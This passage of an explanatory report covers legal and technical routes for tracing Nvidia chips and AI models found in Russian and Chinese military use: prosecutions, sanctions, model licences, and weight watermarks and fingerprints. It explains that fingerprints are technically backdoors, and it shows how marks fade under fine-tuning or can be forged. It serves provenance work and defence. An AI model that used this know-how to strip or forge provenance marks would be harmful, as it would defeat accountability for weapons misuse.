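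According to the Justice Department, Russian companies told Goltsev which parts they wanted. Goltsev ordered them from American manufacturers and distributors under false names such as "Nick Stevens", on behalf of two Brooklyn companies, SH Brothers and SN Electronics. The sellers delivered the parts to addresses in Brooklyn, and Goltsev and Nasriddinov then sent them to intermediaries in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which forwarded them to Russia. Kristina Puzyreva, Goltsev's wife, handled the money through many bank accounts. SH Brothers alone made hundreds of shipments to Russia, worth more than $7 million.

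American sellers could therefore provide orders and invoices, and banks could provide payment records. Messages provided evidence of what the defendants knew. In February 2023, a co-defendant asked Goltsev whether it would be better to tell an American company that the end user was Chinese, and Goltsev agreed, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison*.

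The wreckage played a smaller part. When prosecutors announced the charges, they said that some of the components had the same make, model and part number as ones found in Russian equipment, including Orlan-10 drones, Ka-52 helicopters and T-72B3 tanks. When the judge sentenced Goltsev, the department went further, saying that components he had shipped "were later found" in seized weapons. A shared part number cannot prove that, because distributors sell the same type of chip to thousands of customers. Prosecutors may have had lot codes or serial numbers that they did not publish, or the stronger wording may be a loose description of the original match.

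In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2024), Nasriddinov agreed to plead guilty to one count under the main export-control statute. Conspiring to export controlled goods without a licence breaks that law whether or not the goods end up in a weapon, so prosecutors could win without matching the goods to one.

Federal agents arrested all three on 31 October 2023, just under a year after the seized shipment. Puzyreva pleaded guilty in February 2024 to conspiring to launder money and received 24 months in prison that July. Goltsev and Nasriddinov faced up to 20 years each, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency. Goltsev received 40 months in January 2025. The department's announcement that day describes Nasriddinov both as awaiting sentencing and as already sentenced. By then the government had seized about $1.68 million, less than a quarter of the value of the SH Brothers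 shipments.

The defendants were unusually exposed to prosecution. They bought from American companies, stored the goods in Brooklyn and discussed the scheme in writing, and agents arrested the two Canadians while they were visiting New York. A trader who buys the same chips in Shenzhen and never visits the United States faces few of these risks.

### Sanctioning a drone maker's supplier

On 19 May 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned SMT-iLogic, a Russian company that it said was known to be "involved in the supply chain" for Russian military drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the listing in its account of a related prosecution, which also covers STC, the maker of the Orlan-10 drone and apparently the manufacturer at the end of this supply chain. BIS had added STC to its Entity List in January 2017 for supporting Russian military intelligence. Citing published reporting,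 BIS says Russia's defence ministry paid STC nearly $99 million between February and August 2022.

The Treasury did not publish the evidence behind its decision, but the prosecution gives an idea of how the company bought parts. Between October 2021 and 22 February 2022, two days before Russia invaded Ukraine, iLogic sent $272,830 to Quality Life Cue, a company registered in Brooklyn. Nikolay Grigorev of Brooklyn and Artem Oloviannikov of St Petersburg controlled Quality Life Cue and spent nearly all the money on goods from a Brooklyn electronics distributor. In emails and chats, the defendants discussed getting around American sanctions and using "fictitious" orders to test new supply lines.

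Agents searched Grigorev's home in June 2023, a month after the listing, and found more than 11,500 electronic components that prosecutors said were awaiting export to Russia. He was arrested on 1 November, about 20 months after the last listed payment. He later pleaded guilty, admitting that he had conspired to smuggle more than $250,000 worth of drone technology, according to the Justice Department. Oloviannikov and a third defendant, Nikita Arkhipov, also of St Petersburg, remained at large.

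No component from that pile reached a drone, so prosecutors had no wreckage to match it with. They linked the components to weapons through the customer's identity. Once a government listing has publicly tied a company to drone production, a later investigator only has to show that the goods were meant for that company.

The Treasury still lists suppliers. In September 2026 it sanctioned ten people and entities that it accused of procuring weapons and components for Iran's defence ministry, according to The Insider's *U.S. levies sanctions on suppliers to Iran’s defense industry* (2026). The recipients included HESA, the state company that makes Shahed drones. Suppliers can get around listings by switching to unlisted companies, as Hong Kong traders did within months in 2023.

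### AI chips smuggled to China

Prosecutors don't need a weapon in AI chip smuggling cases either, because sending advanced AI chips to China without a licence is itself the offence. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two American citizens and two Chinese nationals living in the United States (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors in Florida accused them of conspiring to export Nvidia graphics processors to China. According to the indictment, a Tampa company called Janford Realtor bought chips and did no real-estate business. Prosecutors alleged that 400 of Nvidia's A100 processors reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 and that agents stopped two later shipments. The charges came about ten months after the last completed delivery. They were allegations, and the announcement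 covers only the arrests.

A larger case followed in March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to ship servers containing Nvidia chips, worth "billions of dollars", to China. All three had ties to a company in San Jose, California. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

These cases are easier to build than a Jetson case would be. A server full of AI chips costs as much as a house, few companies buy hundreds, and the first sale leaves a large payment that investigators can trace. Investigators have not had to show what the chips did in China, and neither announcement connects the chips to a weapon.

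### Jensen Huang's testimony

In August 2026, after the reports about the Molniya drones, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about Nvidia technology in Russian weapons, according to Prokerala's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, but by then the senators were mainly concerned with China. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that the hearing was called "Protecting America's AI Advantage" and that both opening statements dealt with chips reaching Chinese companies.

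Huang told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers had built the chips into systems. He also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said their users were "obviously" not Nvidia's customers and that knowing the end user was a real problem.

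Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and Huang's relationship with one of its former executives, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang does not believe that the former executive is a Chinese asset. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. This is weak evidence that no smuggling took place, because Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments.

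Huang described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps verify where chips are, and conceded that some customers and countries might refuse it. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its documents and records. That demand is of more immediate use to investigators than Fleet Intelligence.

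On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this three days later, in an interview covered by ABC News' *Blanche* (2026), and said that Nvidia had helped with several ongoing investigations into other companies. President Trump had earlier said that "a pretty good investigation" had exonerated Huang, but Reuters found that the department had opened no formal investigation of Huang before Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive in November. According to the Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Determined Jensen Huang Is Not a Threat* (2026), Blanche based his conclusion on investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer.

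The department's statement therefore means only that investigators looking into other companies' dealings with China had not come across evidence of a crime by Nvidia. It does not address how Jetsons reached Russia, which the investigators may never have looked at. It also does not cover civil penalties, which BIS can impose without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules.

### Why no case rests on a Jetson or a model

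No known prosecution or sanctions listing is based on a Jetson recovered from a weapon. Ukraine's sanctions against what Euromaidan Press called Russia's international AI drone networks are the closest in subject, but the reported evidence for them included engines that Chinese firms had disguised as refrigeration equipment.

A lack of modules does not explain this. Militarnyi lists Jetson Orins in four types of Russian weapon. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that, according to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion.

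Time explains part of it, since the Brooklyn arrests came almost a year after officials seized a shipment, and Ukraine announced the Monochrome missile's module only in August 2026. But time does not explain the case of the Lancet, whose use of a Jetson TX2 became public in March 2023.

The law probably matters more. A serial number will often lead to a lawful sale, because most sales of Jetsons to Hong Kong or Shenzhen need no licence. Whoever later sent the module to Russia may be in a country that does not enforce American sanctions, may have kept no records, and can buy Jetsons from a local shop without involving anyone in Brooklyn. Prosecutors would have to identify them, prove what they knew and bring them to court in the United States.

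A sanctions listing would be easier than a prosecution because the Treasury needs neither an arrest nor proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but it would still need a name. Customs records can provide one without any wreckage, as they did for the Hong Kong companies that shipped Nvidia goods in 2023, so officials who want to sanction a Jetson trader have little reason to start with a recovered module. The module is more useful for choosing which traders to look at first.

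Most of the evidence a prosecutor would use does not exist for AI models. Nobody sells, ships or pays for a downloaded open-weight model, so there is no invoice, customs form or bank transfer. Publishing the weights is also generally legal. Governments have little need to prove which model a Russian drone maker used, because they can already sanction the company for making drones.

The nearest precedent is from January 2025, when BIS added the Chinese model developer Zhipu to its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. This export restriction was based on Zhipu's work and did not depend on finding one of its models in a weapon.

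### The Texas lawsuits

In December 2025, Ukrainian civilian victims of Russian attacks sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas, Kohanets reports in *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*. They say that the companies' chips ended up in Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones. Nvidia is not a defendant.

The suits involve five Ukrainians whom Russian missiles and drones injured or killed. One complaint, about an attack on a large children's hospital, accuses the companies of "willful ignorance" and of failing to screen their distributors or comply with export controls and sanctions, according to The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site. The plaintiffs' lawyers want a jury to decide whether the companies knew, or should have known, where the chips were going. The plaintiffs do not need to show that the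 companies wanted Russia to have them.

The companies succeeded in moving the suits to federal court on 18 February 2026, according to *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026). They then asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater in Dallas to dismiss them. Both sides argued the motion on 19 May (Curriden, 2026). The lead case is *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

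The plaintiffs face two main difficulties. Courts rarely hold a seller responsible for a crime that a stranger commits with its product, and here a foreign army fired the weapons after the chips had passed through several intermediaries. American export law also does not give private parties a general right to sue over violations, so the plaintiffs have to argue that poor compliance is evidence of negligence.

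They also have to connect the companies to particular attacks. A missile that exploded in a hospital leaves few readable chips, so their experts may have to rely on intact missiles of the same type. That could be enough in a civil suit if nearly every such missile contains a Texas Instruments chip. But this evidence would not rule out chips that were old stock Russia bought legally, counterfeits, or parts stripped from appliances. Date codes could rule out only the old stock.

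Ukraine's publications may help the plaintiffs more in proving knowledge. The War & Sanctions portal has named manufacturers beside photographs of their parts since December 2023, which makes it harder for a company to argue that it had no warning about later sales. The portal also includes a call for governments to increase liability for negligence.

If Fitzwater lets the suits continue, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' sales records, checks on distributors and internal emails. Conflict Armament Research can only ask manufacturers for such records, but a company that ignored a court order to produce them would risk penalties.

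## Licence terms on military use

A downloaded model usually comes with a licence, even though it has no invoice or customs form. If a weapon builder breaks the licence, the developer may be able to sue, and a court could order the builder to hand over records that investigators could not otherwise get. But many licences allow military use, and the builders most likely to ignore a ban are in countries where an American judgment has little force.

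### What the licences require

Users of Meta's Llama models have to follow an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities that risk death or injury, listing military uses and warfare first. The policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4 keep the ban. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids removing usage restrictions or safety measures. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes copies of the model to include a notice naming Meta, and any product built on it to display "Built with Llama".

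Ultralytics lets anyone use YOLOv5 free of charge under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), known as AGPL-3.0. The licence mainly requires people who distribute the program to offer recipients its source code on the same terms. Companies that want to keep their code private can buy a commercial licence instead. In one such contract, Ultralytics (2023) let the software company Neural Magic use YOLOv5 "for any purpose" and put it in an unlimited number of products.

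Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the copyright notices stay with the copies. Many Qwen models use Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which forbade military use, and moved to MIT for later versions. PLA academics who recommended the original V3 for military systems were therefore recommending a use that its licence forbade, though DeepSeek is not known to have objected.

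Responsible-AI licences, often called RAIL, let people use and change a model freely, except for listed purposes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found them on 12.1 percent of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and open-source licences on 61.5 percent. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven responsible-AI licences and found that nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The best-known of the seven, which the BigScience project wrote for its language model BLOOM, has no clause on military use, while the one for ccBT, a file-sharing program, prohibits military purposes.

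| Licence | Military use barred? | What users must disclose | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Yes, unless Meta makes an exception | Licence text and a notice naming Meta; newer versions add "Built with Llama" | Meta, in California courts |
| AGPL-3.0 (YOLOv5, free) | No | Source code, to those who receive the program | Ultralytics and any other copyright holder; no court specified |
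| Ultralytics commercial licence (YOLOv5, paid) | Not in the 2023 contract; the company now reviews military uses before signing | Nothing to the public | Ultralytics, in Delaware courts |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT (many Qwen and DeepSeek models) | No | Licence text and copyright notices | The copyright holder; no court specified |
| ccBT's responsible-AI licence | Yes | Source code, under the GPL-2.0 licence that also applies | The copyright holder |

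### Why open-source licences allow military use

A licence that bans military use cannot be an open-source licence in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, sets ten criteria in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Under the fifth, a licence must not discriminate against any person or group, and under the sixth, it must not stop anyone using the program in "a specific field of endeavor". The fifth criterion also means that a licence may remind users to obey export controls but may not make obeying them a condition.

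The Open Source Initiative's sixth criterion bars licences from restricting the fields in which a program can be used. The Initiative's stated reason is that it wanted businesses to join the open-source community and feared that developers would write licences that kept them out. The rule protects armies equally. It also means that a company combining hundreds of open-source programs doesn't have to check each one for forbidden purposes. A developer who objects to weapons, however, can't forbid use of a program in weapons under an open-source licence.

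Meta's executives regularly call Llama open source, but its ban on military use alone means that it does not meet the definition. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* answers the question of whether the models are open source by saying that they have a "bespoke commercial license".

### Meta's ban and its exceptions

In November 2024, the same month it called the PLA's use of its models unauthorised, Meta relaxed its policy for the United States. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that Meta was making Llama available to American government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors (Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). He named 14 partner companies, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Scale AI, another partner, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

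Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). It would add further countries only in consultation with the American government. In both announcements, Meta asked governments to use the models in line with international law but did not rule out their use in weapons.

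Meta made these exceptions without removing the ban. The Llama 3 policy on its website in August 2026 still forbade military use and did not mention allies. Other organisations, including government agencies, can email Meta to request permission case by case. An investigator who found Llama in a military system therefore could not tell from the public licence whether its use was allowed, and would have to ask Meta.

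Kaplan said governments benefit from being able to download Llama and run it without sending sensitive data through another company. Downloading also keeps Meta from enforcing its ban, because the company cannot see how people use a downloaded model, as its FAQ confirms. It learns of a breach only when someone publishes the evidence, as the ChatBIT researchers did.

The licence for Meta's latest open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, does not ban military use. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released the model in August under Apache 2.0. If Chinese military researchers fine-tuned it, Meta could no longer say that this broke the licence.

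### A claim over YOLOv5 in a Russian drone

Suppose Ukraine confirmed the unproven report that the V2U drone runs YOLOv5, and Ultralytics sued the builder. The builder almost certainly has no commercial licence, because Ultralytics does not sell to customers in Russia or Belarus, so it would be relying on the free licence. That licence is now AGPL-3.0, but Ultralytics adopted it only after YOLOv5's first release, according to Microsoft's *License* page. If the builder copied the program early, its copy may be under the earlier licence, GPL-3.0, which has the same rules on the points that matter here.

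AGPL-3.0 allows anyone to run the program, and to change and copy it without conditions as long as they don't pass it on. If the Russian army downloaded YOLOv5, fine-tuned it and used it in drones it built itself, it would not be breaking the licence.

A company that builds the drones and sells them to the army could breach the licence. The drive in each drone contains a copy of the program, so the sale "conveys" the program under the licence, and the company must also supply the source code. It can include the code with the drone, or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to give the code to anyone who possesses the program. A weapon builder would be unlikely to choose the offer, because it would cover the Ukrainian specialists who dismantle the wreck.

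According to Ultralytics' *License YOLO*, even a company that uses YOLO only internally must publish its whole project or buy a commercial licence. This seems to conflict with AGPL-3.0, which lets users make and run private versions without conditions. Ultralytics also says that its Responsible Use Policy applies to users of the free version, and that it can end their licence if they violate the policy. But AGPL-3.0 lets recipients remove any "further restriction" added to its terms, and Ultralytics' *Terms of Service & User Agreement* gives the model licence priority where the two conflict.

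An American court might still side with Ultralytics. In 2020 a federal court in California enforced a restriction that the database company Neo4j had added to AGPL-3.0, although Neo4j had put it in the licence file, while Ultralytics' policy is on its website. Even if a court enforced the policy, it would be of limited use. It requires Ultralytics to review military applications before signing a contract but does not prohibit them, and users of the free version do not sign a contract.

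Ultralytics could sue as the main copyright holder. Outside contributors to YOLOv5 may also have kept rights in their code, which Ultralytics asks them to license to the company. The Free Software Foundation wrote the licence but does not own the program, and people injured by the drone have no rights under the licence.

Ultralytics would have difficulty finding a court where it could enforce its licence. The company's website terms send disputes to arbitration in San Francisco, but nobody has to accept those terms, or even AGPL-3.0, to receive and run a copy of the software. American copyright law generally does not apply to copying done entirely abroad. Ultralytics could sue in Russia, which protects foreign works under an international copyright treaty, but it would be asking a wartime court to rule for an American company against one of the army's suppliers. A Ukrainian court might be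 more willing to hear the case, but the builder probably has no assets in Ukraine for the court to seize.

Ultralytics would also need the name of the company that built the drone, a copy of the drive with a record of who had handled it, and evidence that Ultralytics' code was on the drive. It would then have to show that the company had not given the army the source code, which only the company and the army are likely to know.

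Even if Ultralytics overcame these obstacles, the builder could easily repair the breach. Under AGPL-3.0, a first-time violator who corrects the problem within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice permanently regains its rights. Here, the builder would correct it by giving the Russian army the drone's source code. Because the licence is designed to spread code, enforcing it would not keep the code out of weapons.

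### A claim over ChatBIT

The ChatBIT case is nearly the reverse, because the proof is easy. The researchers' own paper named the base model, the PLA institutes where two of them worked and the military uses they had in mind, so Meta would not have to examine any files.

The six authors built on the original LLaMA, so the policy for Llama 2 does not apply. Meta gave the original only to researchers who applied for it, under a non-commercial licence that also prohibited military purposes. Someone posted the weights online within about a week of the release in February 2023. Meta could check whether any of the six had applied and, if so, sue that person for breach of contract. If the team used the leaked copy without ever agreeing to the licence, Meta would have to rely on copyright.

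The researchers could argue in their defence that ChatBIT was academic work on public information, and that no unit was shown to have used it. This is weak against a ban on military purposes, because they wrote about using the model for strategic planning. The PLA institutes could also claim immunity as part of a foreign state, but the two civilian universities would find that harder.

Winning a lawsuit over ChatBIT would bring Meta little. Under Meta's current licence, a user in breach must delete the model and stop using it, and a judge could order the same. But an American judge has no means of checking a computer in Beijing, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, least of all against military institutes. Meta could also claim little money for a model it gave away free. It is not known to have sued anyone over ChatBIT, and calling the use unauthorised was probably the most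 it could do at reasonable cost.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Both claims would also face the unsettled question of whether copyright covers weights at all. American copyright protects works in which a person has made at least a few creative choices, and hard work or expense alone is not enough. An automatic training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, and the developer could not say why a particular number has the value it does.

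Developers can reply that they chose the training data, network design and training goals, much as an anthology's editor chooses the poems. But a developer's choices influence the weights only indirectly, while an editor's choices are visible in the book. Courts do not seem to have decided whether developers hold copyright in the weights. The copyright notice that Meta requires in every copy of Llama cannot settle the question, since a notice does not create a right.

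By contrast, copyright clearly covers the program code around a model, because programmers write it. Ultralytics would have a fairly strong claim if a drone's drive contained its Python code. The claim would be weaker if the drive contained only compiled weights and the builder's own software, and weakest if the builder had used Ultralytics' code to train a detector from scratch. AGPL-3.0 covers a program's output only if the output itself counts as a protected work based on the program, but Ultralytics maintains that every model trained with its code falls under the licence.

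If copyright does not protect model weights, a licence is only a contract between the developer and the people who accepted it, so it would not bind someone who got the weights from a friend or a public copy. A ban on military use would bind an American contractor who had clicked "accept", but not a Russian workshop that copied the file from a forum.

### How restrictions disappear

Licence terms can also be lost long before a model reaches a weapon builder, because people who adapt and republish models often attach a different licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, using data on 1.6 million models. They picked about 9,100 popular models and searched for them in software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They kept only programs whose code ran the model, then compared the models' licences with the programs' licences.

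By the study's rules, 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between a model and a program broke the model's licence. About 85 percent of these violations involved programs under permissive licences that used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Meta's. Only 0.4 percent of the programs that used such models kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how violations are counted. Jewitt and colleagues counted a violation if a program did not carry forward the terms of an AI licence. When they applied the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which has no rules for AI licences, the figure fell to 3.2 percent. The higher figure probably overstates the number of actual breaches, because many programs contain only an instruction to download the model, and a programmer who shares such a program has not distributed the model. But the higher figure is a fair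 measure of how often the next recipient will see no sign of the restrictions.

Relabelling also happens when people fine-tune a model and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, ordered licences by the direction in which they changed from parent model to descendant. Seven of the first eight were commercial or restrictive, including those for Llama and Google's Gemma, so models tended to move from these to more open ones. The study concluded that the pull toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

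A careful publisher can avoid mislabelling a component's licence. Microsoft distributes its wildlife-monitoring software under the MIT licence, but warns users that one of the detectors it offers, trained with Ultralytics' package, falls under AGPL-3.0.

The licence file on a recovered drive is poor evidence of where the model came from. A detector with an MIT label may descend from YOLOv5, and a language model with an Apache label may descend from Llama. Relabelling does not cancel the original restrictions, since people cannot give away rights they don't have. But it lets a contractor say truthfully that it never saw a ban on military use, which would make a deliberate breach harder to prove.

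### Where the terms have an effect

Licence terms work best on companies that would suffer from breaking them. Lockheed Martin and the other contractors that Clegg named can easily be sued in American courts and could not risk building a product on a model whose licence forbade its purpose. Meta's exception was therefore valuable to them. The ban had restrained American arms makers more than the PLA, whose researchers had already used the model without permission.

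Commercial licences also give the developer information about its customers. Ultralytics records what each paying customer intends to do and where it is based, and checks customers against sanctions lists. A drone maker in a NATO country would have to go through this review if it wanted to keep its code private, and the contract would document the company and the model it used. If the company broke the terms, Ultralytics could end the contract after giving it 30 days to fix the breach.

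Some developers gate their free models, which means they ask for personal details before a download. Meta asks for a name, country and organisation, and Hugging Face lets other developers do the same. This gives investigators a list to search when a model turns up in a weapon, and an email address at a military academy would be a strong lead. But people can enter false details, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can republish them without a gate, as happened to the original LLaMA within days of its release.

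A hosting website can also remove a model for breach of its licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of how such sites set and apply their rules, describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, citing a section of the underlying project's licence. The site could do the same to a version of Llama that someone had openly fine-tuned for artillery planning. Removal does not affect copies already downloaded, but Hugging Face publishes takedown notices, which can leave a public record of who posted the model and when.

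It is hard to tell how often developers enforce their rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers. All ten published a list of forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced it.

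## Watermarks and fingerprints placed in a model

A mark inside a model is harder to lose than a licence file because it is part of the numbers that make the model work. The developer has to place it before release and keep some of its details secret.

An examiner needs the model's file to look for a weight watermark, but only has to run the model to check a fingerprint's secret inputs. A text watermark is a pattern in the sentences a language model writes, and an examiner needs only the text to find it.

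### Marks in generated text

The most common text watermark uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into "green" and "red" before each word is chosen, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Suppose a quarter of the words are green at each step. A person who writes 200 words without knowing the key will use about 50 green ones, give or take six. If a 200-word passage has 100 green words, a watermarked model almost certainly wrote it.

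A text watermark cannot help trace a drone's object detector, which produces no text, but it could help trace the language models that armies adapt for staff work. Providers normally add the watermark while the model is choosing words, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can skip that step. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore examined ways to build the watermark into the weights, so that the model favours the watermark's "green" words without a separate step.

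One way to watermark a model is to train it on text written by another model that is already watermarked. The new model learns to produce the same watermark, so the same detector can recognise its text. This could matter in the dispute over Chinese distillation of American models. If an American provider watermarked its hosted model's answers, a model trained on them might show traces of the watermark. The traces would probably be faint, because developers mix such answers with much other data.

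### Random noise in the weights

The simplest weight watermark is random noise. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small random number to each weight in part of one layer of a language model. It draws the numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. The paper reports that the noise caused essentially no loss in the model's quality.

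Call the original weights w and the noise s. The maker publishes w + s and keeps both w and s secret. If an investigator later recovers a model whose weights in the same layer are w′, the maker can calculate

T = (w′ − w) · s / (σ‖w′ − w‖).

The top line multiplies each difference between the suspect weights and the originals by the noise in the same position and adds up the products. If the suspect weights contain the noise, most products are positive and the sum is large. Otherwise the positive and negative products roughly cancel. ‖w′ − w‖ is the overall size of the difference, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

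If whoever produced w′ had no connection with s, the numerator is a weighted sum of independent normal values, so it is also normal. Its standard deviation is σ‖w′ − w‖, the denominator, so T follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the suspect weights are. The maker therefore knows the false-alarm rate without testing thousands of unrelated models.

An unrelated model gives a T above 3 about once in 740 tests, so a company that used that threshold to check every detector it could find would get some false alarms. It gives a T of 10 or more about once in 10^23 tests, which rules out chance. Even then, a laboratory may have mixed up two files, or someone may have obtained s and added it to another model.

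The maker must also have fixed s before seeing the suspect weights, because "noise" that gives a large T is easy to construct afterwards. The maker could prove this by depositing a hash of s with a third party on the day of release. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) treats forged marks as a main weakness of weight watermarks, along with overwriting, in which someone adds a second mark to a released model and claims the model as their own. The original maker can answer that claim by producing an earlier copy without the second mark.

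Adding up many tiny effects makes the test sensitive. In an unchanged copy, T is about the square root of the number of marked weights, so a million marked weights give a T of about 1,000. Fine-tuning adds its own changes, which dilute the noise. If these changes are unrelated to s, T falls as follows.

| Typical change to each marked weight in fine-tuning | T |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| As large as the noise | 707 |
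| 10 times as large | 100 |
| 100 times as large | 10 |

In practice T may fall faster, because training can push weights back toward their original values if the noise was hurting the model. A T near 0 does not prove that a model is unrelated, because a model distilled from a marked one has new weights that do not contain the noise.

The test needs every weight from the suspect model's marked layer, in its original position and at its original scale. A compiled detector recovered from a drone may not meet those conditions. Some marks survive more changes to the weights. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) reports detecting its mark in every case after researchers multiplied the marked weights by a constant.

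GaussMark itself tests text, so the examiner does not need the suspect's weights file. Block and colleagues calculate how a small change in each marked weight would alter the model's probability of writing a given passage, and put those values in the formula in place of w′ − w. The statistics work the same way.

### Secret inputs and answers

To make a fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give chosen answers to, say, 100 secret inputs. An input for a language model might be a meaningless string of words, and the answer an unrelated word. Suppose an unmarked model would give each secret answer by chance once in 1,000 tries. The probability of exactly k matches is

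C(100, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from 100. Adding up the cases from five matches upward gives about 7 in 100 million. The model could forget 95 of its 100 secret answers and the maker could still recognise it.

The result depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which the maker has to check on unmarked models. An unmarked image classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds might match a secret answer by luck one time in ten. Ten matches out of 100 would then be normal, and 20 or more would happen about twice in 1,000 tests. *DeepTracer* (2025), a fingerprint for image classifiers, sets its threshold at 20 percent of the secret inputs after comparing marked and unmarked models. The calculation also assumes that matches are independent. If the secret inputs resemble one another, a single quirk in an unmarked model could produce several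 matches.

An examiner can check a compiled model for a fingerprint because this only requires running the model. Fingerprints would also suit Ukraine, which has not let outsiders examine the models from recovered drones. A developer could send its secret pictures to the Ukrainian laboratory, which would run the detector on them and report the boxes it draws, without handing over the model. But the developer would have to trust the laboratory with the pictures, since anyone who knows them can try to train the model to stop giving the fingerprint's answers.

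Another drawback is that the developer has to alter the model, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A fingerprint is technically a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Hospitals or carmakers may not want one in a model they rely on, even if the developer explains why it is there.

A court might also trust a fingerprint less than a weight watermark. *Robust and Stealthy White-Box Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection* (2026) argues that, with a fingerprint, the accused can say the examiner picked odd inputs, and the examiner can suspect the accused of altering the outputs. With a weight watermark, both sides can repeat the same calculation on the same file.

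### Tests on altered language models

Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well marks survive the changes users commonly make to models. They marked the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, altered it, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens each. The table gives the share of passages in which the detector found the mark, at a setting that wrongly flags 5 percent of unmarked text. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, pruning sets the less important ones to zero, and merging combines the weights of two models.

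| Change to the marked model | GaussMark | Text watermark trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 91–97% | 98–100% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 68% | 50% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 96% | 99% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |

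The marks survived compression because compression is meant to change a model's behaviour as little as possible. Fine-tuning on broad material weakened them most. The army projects described in published papers usually fine-tune on a narrow subject, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that a mark fades fastest in the subject of the new training. The test passages in the table were continuations of news-like text, so the mathematics rows overstate how well the marks survive. A military model's mark would probably be easier to detect in text about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, than in text about artillery.

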